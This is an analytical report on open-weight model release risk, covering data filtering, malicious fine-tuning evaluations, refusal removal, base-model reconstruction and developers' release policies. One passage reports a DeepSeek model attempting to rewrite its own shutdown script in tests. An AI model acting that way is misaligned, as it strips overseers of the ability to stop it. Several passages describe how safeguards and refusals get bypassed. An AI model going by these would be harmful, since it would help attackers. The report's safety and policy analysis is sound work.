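The largest published comparison concerns hacking. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. During development, the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had tried to teach it this. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the midtraining text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept general programming tasks.

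Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
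| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points, or about a sixth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. British and American government testers had also found Kimi K3 fairly weak at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on a different test, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

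The difference would matter even less to someone with time to spare, because people who run the weights themselves can make more than three attempts. If every attempt at every task were equally likely to succeed, the released model would need only five attempts per task to beat the other version's three-attempt score. It would probably need more, because real tasks vary in difficulty.

This is a weaker test of filtering than the experiments in biology, because the removal came late. Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in its main pretraining. A model trained from scratch without any security text might do considerably worse.

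### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Still, filtering may never work as well for hacking as for biology. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and write and debug a program. These are ordinary programming skills, and a coding model without them wouldn't be useful. By contrast, a model with general knowledge of biology won't know the result of a particular experiment it has never read about.

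An exploit is also much quicker to check than a laboratory procedure, so an agent can learn by trial and error what its training data left out. Filtering should therefore protect best where success depends on specific facts that are hard to guess and slow to check.

Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. The example of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that much of a model's hacking ability can survive the loss of later security training, but it can't show how much of that ability came from harmless code and how much from security text in the original pretraining.

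If the removal had worked completely, it would have made the model less useful to defenders too. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) summarises the company's argument that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that can't recognise exploitable flaws is little help with that work. Attackers and defenders both need this skill, so any filtering that makes a model less useful to attackers is likely to make it less useful to defenders as well. By contrast, few people outside specialist laboratories need a model with knowledge of dangerous biological viruses.

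### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Instead of withholding dangerous text, a developer can let the model learn from it and try to control where in the weights the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues call their version of this selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer of the model for the unwanted subject, then treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
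- For text that clearly belongs elsewhere, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- Text with no clear label can change all the weights, as in normal training.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. When a filter misses text, the model learns from all of it. With this method, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text about the subject tends to change that part most, even though nothing forces it to. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, deliberately left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to remove the model's Spanish. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled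 amount.

They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, this model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% to 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model that had been through unlearning needed 13 million. These models are tiny, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text. The researchers expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

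A single training run of this kind produces two models, because the developer can keep a copy from before the reserved weights were erased. It could publish the model with those weights erased and host the full one for vetted researchers. If it filtered the training data instead, it would have to train a second model to offer both.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts, and training on general text updates only the original ones. During training on general text, the router's scores for the designated experts are −∞, so it can never choose them. Because the original experts no longer train on hazardous text, what they had already learned about it should fade. The developer can then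 remove the designated experts.

This method moves knowledge that a model already has, so a developer would not need to repeat pretraining. But it freezes the parts of the model that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain. Fine-tuning may also quickly restore knowledge that was weakened but not removed, as it often does after unlearning.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a developer could in principle try this on a model like it. Hacking would be a poor subject to start with, because general programming text would still teach the original experts most of the skills that an exploit requires, and removing the designated experts would leave those skills in place.

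## What releasing the base model adds to risk and to benefit

If a developer publishes a tuned model, whether to publish its base model as well depends on what the base weights let people do that the tuned weights don't. A base model will help with many harmful requests if the prompt contains the right demonstrations, but so will a tuned model once someone has removed its refusals.

### Marginal risk, step by step

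Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk, meaning the extra risk to society from a release compared with a stated baseline, such as closed models or older technology like web search. They propose six steps for assessing it. Here, the baseline is a world in which the tuned weights are already public.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
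2. Describe the risk that already exists. Here it includes whatever people can do with the tuned weights, with copies that no longer refuse, and with every other public model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law. Most of these work equally well whichever weights an attacker used.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the existing risk despite these defences.
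5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, since they can use the model too.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A formula makes the fourth step more precise. Let V(θ, b) be the most harm that a user with budget b (money, skill and time) could do with weights θ. Publishing the base weights as well as the tuned ones adds

Δ(b) = max[V(θ_base, b), V(θ_tuned, b)] − V(θ_tuned, b)

This is zero whenever the tuned weights are at least as good a starting point for that user and purpose. A base model can therefore be dangerous in itself and still add no risk. (The formula assumes that users pick the better starting point, which novices often won't.)

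Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They also applied the steps to two harms themselves and got opposite results. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the model with people who have no technical skill. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the models too. So it makes little sense to ask how risky a release is without specifying the harm and the users.

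### Three users and three harms

The table gives a rough judgement of what base weights add for three of the many kinds of user, once the tuned weights are public.

| Harm | Curious novice | Skilled developer | Well-funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | A little, for a short time | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Hazardous biology | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless the developer suppressed knowledge after pretraining | Perhaps a little, as a starting point for its own training |
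| Automated hacking | Nothing usable | Almost nothing | Perhaps a little, as a starting point for its own training |

Writing abusive text takes no expertise, and a base model will do it after a few examples. A novice could use a new base model for this before anyone has published a copy of the tuned model with its refusals removed. A skilled developer can remove the refusals without waiting. The novice's head start may last only days, and older models already write insults well. A base model's more varied output might help someone who wants thousands of messages that don't look alike, but varying the prompts to a tuned model without refusals would probably work too.

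In biology, a novice's main difficulty is telling whether an answer is right. A prompted base model makes this harder, because it is usually less reliable than the tuned version and sounds just as confident. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies used models that are now very old, and progress since then strengthens the case for worrying about capable models in general, but for a novice the tuned model is the more capable one.

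The exception in the table concerns when a developer applies its safeguards. If it filters hazardous material out of the pretraining text, both the base and tuned models lack that knowledge. If it lets the model learn the material and then suppresses it, through unlearning or circuit breaking, the base weights still contain it. Publishing those weights would spare attackers the work of restoring the knowledge to the tuned model. At present that is little work, since such suppression is easy to undo. If researchers find ways to make suppression last, the case for withholding base models will become much stronger.

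The table covers only deliberate misuse, but base weights can also contribute to accidents. A company that adapts a tuned model to its own documents will often keep some of the refusals. If it starts from the base model and doesn't think about safety, its customers get whatever caution the model learned in pretraining. Tse and colleagues also warn that when a few open base models underlie a large share of products, one flaw can cause failures in all those products. Kapoor and colleagues expect openness to reduce this danger, because people can customise open models more and the resulting products will differ more. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how much companies change the models they download.

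### Hacking and the value of later training

Automated hacking is a long agent task, and skill at such tasks depends heavily on training after pretraining. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro share their main pretraining, yet the later model was far better at hacking, even without the security material that Moonshot had removed. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports particularly large improvements in work that involves repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. The base model from K3's pretraining would have given an attacker none of these improvements. A checkpoint taken after midtraining might have given some of them, which is another reason to ask what a developer means by "base".

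Attackers also have strong tuned models to choose from. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They found that it can build complete working attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but others have found the model capable too. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes a test on the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

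Those results undermine the low estimate that Kapoor and colleagues gave for software flaws in 2024. They had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The comparison is loose, because finding a new flaw is a different task from exploiting one that a fix reveals. Defenders do benefit from open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the same article thinks such benefits are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

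This dispute is about capable tuned models. Someone who wants to attack a browser would get much further with GLM-5.3 than by writing demonstrations for a base model. The newer evidence therefore raises the estimate of existing risk in step two, but not the estimate of how much risk a base model adds.

A well-funded team might be the exception. It could train a model to hack by trial and error, and some reinforcement learning experiments suggest that a base model has more room to improve this way than one whose answers have already become uniform. But the team would have to repeat the general tool-use training that the tuned model has already had, and for most teams the cost would probably outweigh the advantage.

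### Withholding the base model behind gpt-oss

OpenAI published only the tuned versions of gpt-oss in August 2025. Within two weeks, VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had turned the smaller model back into something close to a base model.

Morris first tried to do this with prompts, which didn't work. He then reasoned that if tuning had left most of the pretrained model in place, a small change to the weights should be enough to restore it. He trained an add-on equal in size to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion weights, using about 20,000 ordinary web documents. Training took four days on eight high-end chips.

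The resulting model continues text, no longer reasons step by step by default, and answers requests that the original refuses. It sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot if the prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". Morris regards this as a remnant of the tuning, although real base models do it too. He says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but not its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error, because that requires the real base model.

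The error hardly matters for misuse. When the rebuilt model works as well as the real one, publishing the real one saves an attacker at most four days of computing on eight chips. Most attackers would save less, because they would simply remove the model's refusals and keep its ability to reason.

For research, the error matters a great deal. If a researcher wants to know which habits gpt-oss learned in tuning, any difference between the tuned model and Morris's model could come from OpenAI's tuning or from Morris's attempt to reverse it. Keeping the base weights private therefore probably hinders researchers more than attackers. The evidence is a single demonstration on a fairly small model, with informal tests. Much heavier later training may be harder to reverse, though it would also make the tuned weights more attractive to attackers.

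### OpenAI's worst-case evaluation

Testing gpt-oss only as released would have suggested that it contained almost no knowledge of biological threats. It refused to answer a set of questions on the subject that called for long written answers, so it scored zero. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) produced this result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, they made several versions of the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one only to stop refusing,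 and trained others to also be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Comparing these versions helps show whether the model failed at a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

The study used o3 as one baseline, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The study also used a group of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, as a baseline for what people could already download.

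In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and lower on OpenAI's three other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1. Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. On most of the tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without a browser.

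In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level competition exercises, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3. In simulated networks, where models had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. The model failed mostly because it was a poor agent that wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set. Someone could make that many attempts in private, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

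According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models for harm. But the training data for hacking contained no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software, the tools were basic, and nobody tried further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who addressed these limitations might have got more from the model, so the results are best read as a minimum estimate of the harm it could enable.

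OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six it considered most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. The criteria matter because o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI limited it to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

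This kind of study follows from the argument's third conclusion, that a release should be judged by what its weights allow. It also shows that demonstrations alone would be a poor test, because an evaluator who only wrote prompts would have missed whatever the training added. The study doesn't show whether starting from a base model would give a different result, because every version started from nearly finished tuned weights. That was the right choice for gpt-oss, since those were the weights people would get. A developer that also plans to publish a base model should run the same test from both starting points and judge the release by the worse result.

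### What base models are good for

Much of what researchers know about tuning comes from comparing a model before and after it. Lin and colleagues needed both versions to compare token rankings, and Kissane and colleagues needed both to compare refusal directions. Researchers with only tuned models could not investigate the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability. Tse and colleagues point out that some alignment and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) requires the weights themselves. Tuned weights are enough for part of this work, but comparing a model before and after tuning also requires the base weights.

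Base models also allow fair tests of training methods. A researcher can compare two kinds of safety training by applying each to a copy of the same base model. Starting from a tuned model would mix the effects of both methods with those of the developer's earlier training. When An and colleagues trained models on answers without questions, the result was interesting only because the models had not yet been through ordinary instruction tuning. Better safety training methods could make future tuned models safer, including hosted ones.

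VentureBeat notes that researchers also value base models because their output is more varied and less constrained. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including toxic posts. A tuned assistant would simulate a crowd poorly, since it tends to answer everything in the same helpful voice. Novelists may want varied output for similar reasons. But freer output can cause problems for the developer. In short tests, Morris's model reproduced passages from three of six copyrighted books, which is useful to people who study memorisation but less welcome to the books' publishers.

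Base models are a natural starting point for building assistants in small languages that large companies neglect. People who build them usually have more ordinary text in the language than sample conversations, so they can continue pretraining on the text and then tune the model on the conversations. If they start with a tuned model, the new pretraining may damage its refusals and its ability to hold a conversation, so they might have to repeat the tuning anyway. The original developer's tuning may also reflect foreign ideas about politeness or controversial subjects. Kapoor and colleagues regard it as a benefit of open weights that more people can decide what behaviour is acceptable, and a base model has fewer of those decisions built in.

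Base weights directly benefit researchers and developers, and most people who download a model will never need them. Even researchers and developers can do less with the weights if they lack the training data. Kapoor and colleagues explain that nobody can trace a model's biases back to its training text without seeing that text. Still, the benefits are fairly specific to base weights, while most of the harms are also possible with tuned ones. For a developer that has already decided to publish the tuned model, and has not relied on suppressing knowledge after pretraining, the balance of risk and benefit favours publishing both.

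### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline for any new release depends on what is already available. The best open models are now some months behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary with the measure used.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many tests to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the lag at release is more useful for comparing models. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

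Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers of open models prepare more for tests they can see. If so, indexes based on public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

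In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Barry gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks about five months before Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could. In the meantime, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A gap of this size gives defenders useful warning if they have access to the stronger model and enough time to install the fixes.

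Open releases may add to the risk even when hosted models are several months ahead. A hosted model can be more capable but less useful to an attacker, because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what attackers could get from hosted models in biology. That was a cautious estimate of the danger hosted models already posed, but it makes the marginal risk of an open release look smaller than a comparison with a well-guarded model would.

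All these estimates compare tuned models. A prompted base model would usually be further behind, especially on agent tasks, so releasing one is unlikely to change the baseline when its tuned version is already public. If the developer publishes only the base model, it should be compared with other developers' open models. Such a release could add more, because a capable team could do the missing training and publish the result.

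### Small additions over many releases

Marginal risk has an awkward property when developers use it repeatedly. Let Rₙ be the risk from everything public after release n. The marginal risk of that release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, and adding up the marginal risks of a whole series gives

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the best public model scores 60. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, the seventh will score 81. All seven developers could truthfully have reported that their model was barely better than what was already available, especially if the test has a margin of error of several points.

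Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach. They recommend also considering absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small increases. In the example, a developer would report both the gain of three points and the number of points left before 80. This works only if someone has decided what level is dangerous and published it, which OpenAI had not done for gpt-oss.

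Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American developers abandoned open weights, Chinese models would take their place and the risks would grow. This argument compares a release with what other developers will soon publish rather than with what is public today. Hedlin's prediction may well be right, since most of the capable open models are already Chinese. But developers in every country can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, each release will seem to add almost no risk while the total risk keeps rising.

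Publishing a base model beside its tuned version normally adds little to the total risk at release. It may add more later, because anyone can apply new training methods to old weights. The same is true of tuned weights, and newer models will usually overtake both before the difference matters much. Even so, a worst-case evaluation measures only what people could do with the methods available at the time. When OpenAI tested its models for hacking, poor agent skills were holding them back, and developers have since become much better at teaching those skills.

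## How developers and governments decide on release

OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on criteria it kept private. Several developers have since stated in advance when they would withhold weights, and governments have begun making rules too. A policy's effect on base models depends on whether models are judged by their default behaviour or by what their weights make possible, and on whether a base model needs separate approval.

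### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on model risks. The company says it remains committed to open weights. But according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), models it approves for its own website and API will no longer automatically qualify to have their weights released.

DeepSeek rates each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that each area gets its own rating, so an otherwise unremarkable model could still get the strictest rating for hacking. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. In the table, m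 is the new model's level in one area, o is the level of the strongest model anyone can download, and f is the level of the leading hosted models.

| Tier | Level in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | m < o | Routine assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ m < f | A "red-line" analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, and approval by an ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
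| L3 | m ≥ f | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

Red lines are outcomes that count as unacceptable no matter how many other models could cause them. DeepSeek takes its categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

The tiers depend on how a model compares with the best open and hosted models, so a model that DeepSeek hasn't released can change tier even though its abilities stay the same. For example, a model that scores 82 in hacking is in L3 if the best open model scores 60 and the best hosted one scores 80. If a hosted rival then reaches 90, the model drops to L2, and if another company publishes weights that score 85, it drops to L1.

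This makes sense if only marginal risk matters. But the policy's red-line analysis, which covers absolute danger, starts at L2. If the best open model had already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1 and publish it after a routine assessment. Its staff could still object, since 程 reports that they must record each release's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, but the tiers require less scrutiny of an L1 model.

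Outsiders will find it difficult to check these decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, law, safety and product development. But DeepSeek requires a model's evaluators to be independent of those who manage its release, and it will include a summary of the results and its reasons for publishing in each model's documentation.

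### Filters, refusals and tendencies

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that run on its servers. In a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so approving a release based on the 12% figure would have meant approving a different system from the one they receive.

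But an attacker would remove more than the filters. DeepSeek also trained refusals into the weights, and press accounts of the policy don't describe testers removing them. Doing so could make a large difference, as it did when Dombrowski and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 models. Testing knowledge with harmless questions would avoid the problem.

DeepSeek also considers whether a model tends to use its abilities. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company reasons that a model that can deceive people is different from one that also tends to do so. This distinction is sensible for loss of control, where the worry is what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. It is much less useful for deliberate misuse of open weights, because an attacker who writes the whole prompt can supply the tendency with a few demonstrations.

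None of the conditions in these accounts distinguishes base models from tuned ones, although DeepSeek published both versions of V4-Flash. If DeepSeek does so again, a single rating might cover two sets of weights that have the same knowledge but behave very differently by default.

It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. On 4 December, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha had to work from copies others had saved.

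### Zones and lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It comes closer than DeepSeek's policy to assessing what people could do with released weights. They would measure what a hosted model can do with its system prompt, refusals and monitoring in place, but for open weights they would measure the most that a well-resourced user could make the model capable of by fine-tuning it.

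They also recommend lower thresholds for open weights, so an ability level that is acceptable in a hosted model could be too dangerous to publish, because people will run the weights in many settings and a single release reaches every kind of attacker at once. The lower threshold applies to the model's ability as released, before any further fine-tuning. Suppose the limit for a hosted model is 80 on some test, and fine-tuning usually adds 10 points. A developer that tests only the released version should then set its limit at 70. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model and measured 78, comparing that score with 70 would count the 10 points twice. The developer would still need some margin below 80, because more people can use the weights and nobody can recall them.

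The framework gives no such numbers. Under it, developers weigh four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The threshold can move as society's ability to withstand harm changes. If every company that makes DNA to order checked its orders for dangerous sequences, a model that helps design them would be less dangerous, and publishing it might become acceptable.

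The result of this judgement puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions that other people modify | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and the hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or only hosts the model while testing continues |
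| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

The condition for the green zone covers uncensored copies, which appear soon after many releases, so a developer can't get a model with severe dangers into that zone by training it to refuse. Filtering the pretraining text could work if it left the model ignorant enough that retraining it would be expensive. A model in the yellow zone might also move to green if defences improve. If neither happens, it should stay behind some kind of gate indefinitely, which a company that has promised its users open weights may find hard to accept.

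The framework has no separate rule for base models, meaning pretrained models that have not been tuned. Its table of zones uses "base model" differently, to mean the model as released, in contrast to versions that others modify. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the training after pretraining or the form of release. A base model and its tuned version differ in their training after pretraining, so on a natural reading, a developer that publishes both should test both.

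### GLM-5.3 and the use of stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people would use its abilities for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

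Tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that the stages did not produce safeguards that hold. But staging can give security teams time to look for the flaws that the model is good at finding and fix them before attackers get the model. Judging whether Z.ai's partners had enough time would require figures on how many flaws they found and repaired.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, points out that under this approach defenders learn by working with capable models, but each group that gets access adds people who might misuse them. The company suggests monitored access, fine-tuning on its own servers and vetting defenders as intermediate steps. It also wants the steps to follow quickly, because what defenders learn from a model is less useful once better ones are out.

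Staged access can also fail to show how a base model will behave. Partners who use a tuned model through a server usually can't write the whole prompt, though anyone can after the weights are released. If the developer plans to release the base model too, partners should be able to send it raw text during the early stages.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab explained how it decided to publish the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, neither of which was at the frontier. It mainly asked whether the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. DeepSeek's policy uses the same comparison to separate L1 from L2, and the comparison has the same weakness here if many developers use it one after another.

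The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use, ordinary requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The last set paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looked similar, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Handshake AI tested how the models treat vulnerable users, including people who ask about suicide or eating disorders.

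Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned the models to estimate the worst that others could do with them. The assessment therefore covered both the models' default behaviour, which matters most for ordinary users, and what people could do with access to the weights. From all the results, the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Besides comparing abilities, it asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running the model, could make existing dangers easier to exploit. By this standard, a base model often looks less worrying than its tuned version because getting reliable answers from it takes more skill.

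### Which developers publish base models

Release policies may not mention base models, and developers' choices about them in 2025 and 2026 don't follow a clear pattern.

| Release | Base model public? | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes | DeepSeek built R1 on the separately published DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights (2025) | Yes | |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights (2025) | No | |
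| gpt-oss, both sizes (2025) | No | An outsider later rebuilt an approximation of the smaller one |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes | Copies from partway through training are public as well |
| Trinity Large (2026) | Yes | Arcee published a "Base", and a "TrueBase" without instruction data |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | Yes | |

Arcee AI gives research as a reason for publishing TrueBase. Safety may be one reason some models have no public base version, but it is probably not the only one. Alibaba publishes tuned versions of its models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, but a base version of only the smaller one. It would be odd for the company to consider the smaller base model safe and the larger one dangerous. A commercial motive would explain the difference at least as well, since a good base model helps competitors build their own products.

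If OpenAI kept the base version of gpt-oss private because tests showed that it added risk, other developers should know about those tests. A decision based only on a lack of demand would not be evidence about safety. Developers could state their reason for withholding a base model in one sentence of the model's documentation, so that others can learn from the decision.

### European and Chinese rules

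The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers base models without needing to mention them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations in pretraining is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 100 billion weights, a model passes the limit after about 17 trillion tokens. Nobody needs to have tuned it by then, and its behaviour plays no part in the calculation. The presumption is a crude guide to danger, but it looks at what went into the weights and can't be fooled by refusals.

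The Act spares developers of models released under free and open licences some of its documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Tse and colleagues describe what the accompanying Code of Practice expects of developers whose models do pose systemic risk, including those with open weights. These developers have to evaluate the model, attack it to find its weaknesses, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and intrusion. With open weights, tracking incidents is much harder because the developer can't see who is using them, and protecting the weights against theft matters mainly before release.

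Under the European rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its legal provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. This works for a company that retrains a model on biology papers, but not for one that turns a base model into an assistant with a thousand-token prompt, because the weights don't change. That company may have other duties as the seller of a product, but the original developer would remain the model's provider under the modification rule.

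China's guidance puts more weight on what users are told. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about a model's risks and the security duties that come with downloading it, and state which uses they prohibit. Warnings can help a well-meaning business but won't stop an attacker, and prohibitions often get lost when someone uploads a modified copy under a new name.

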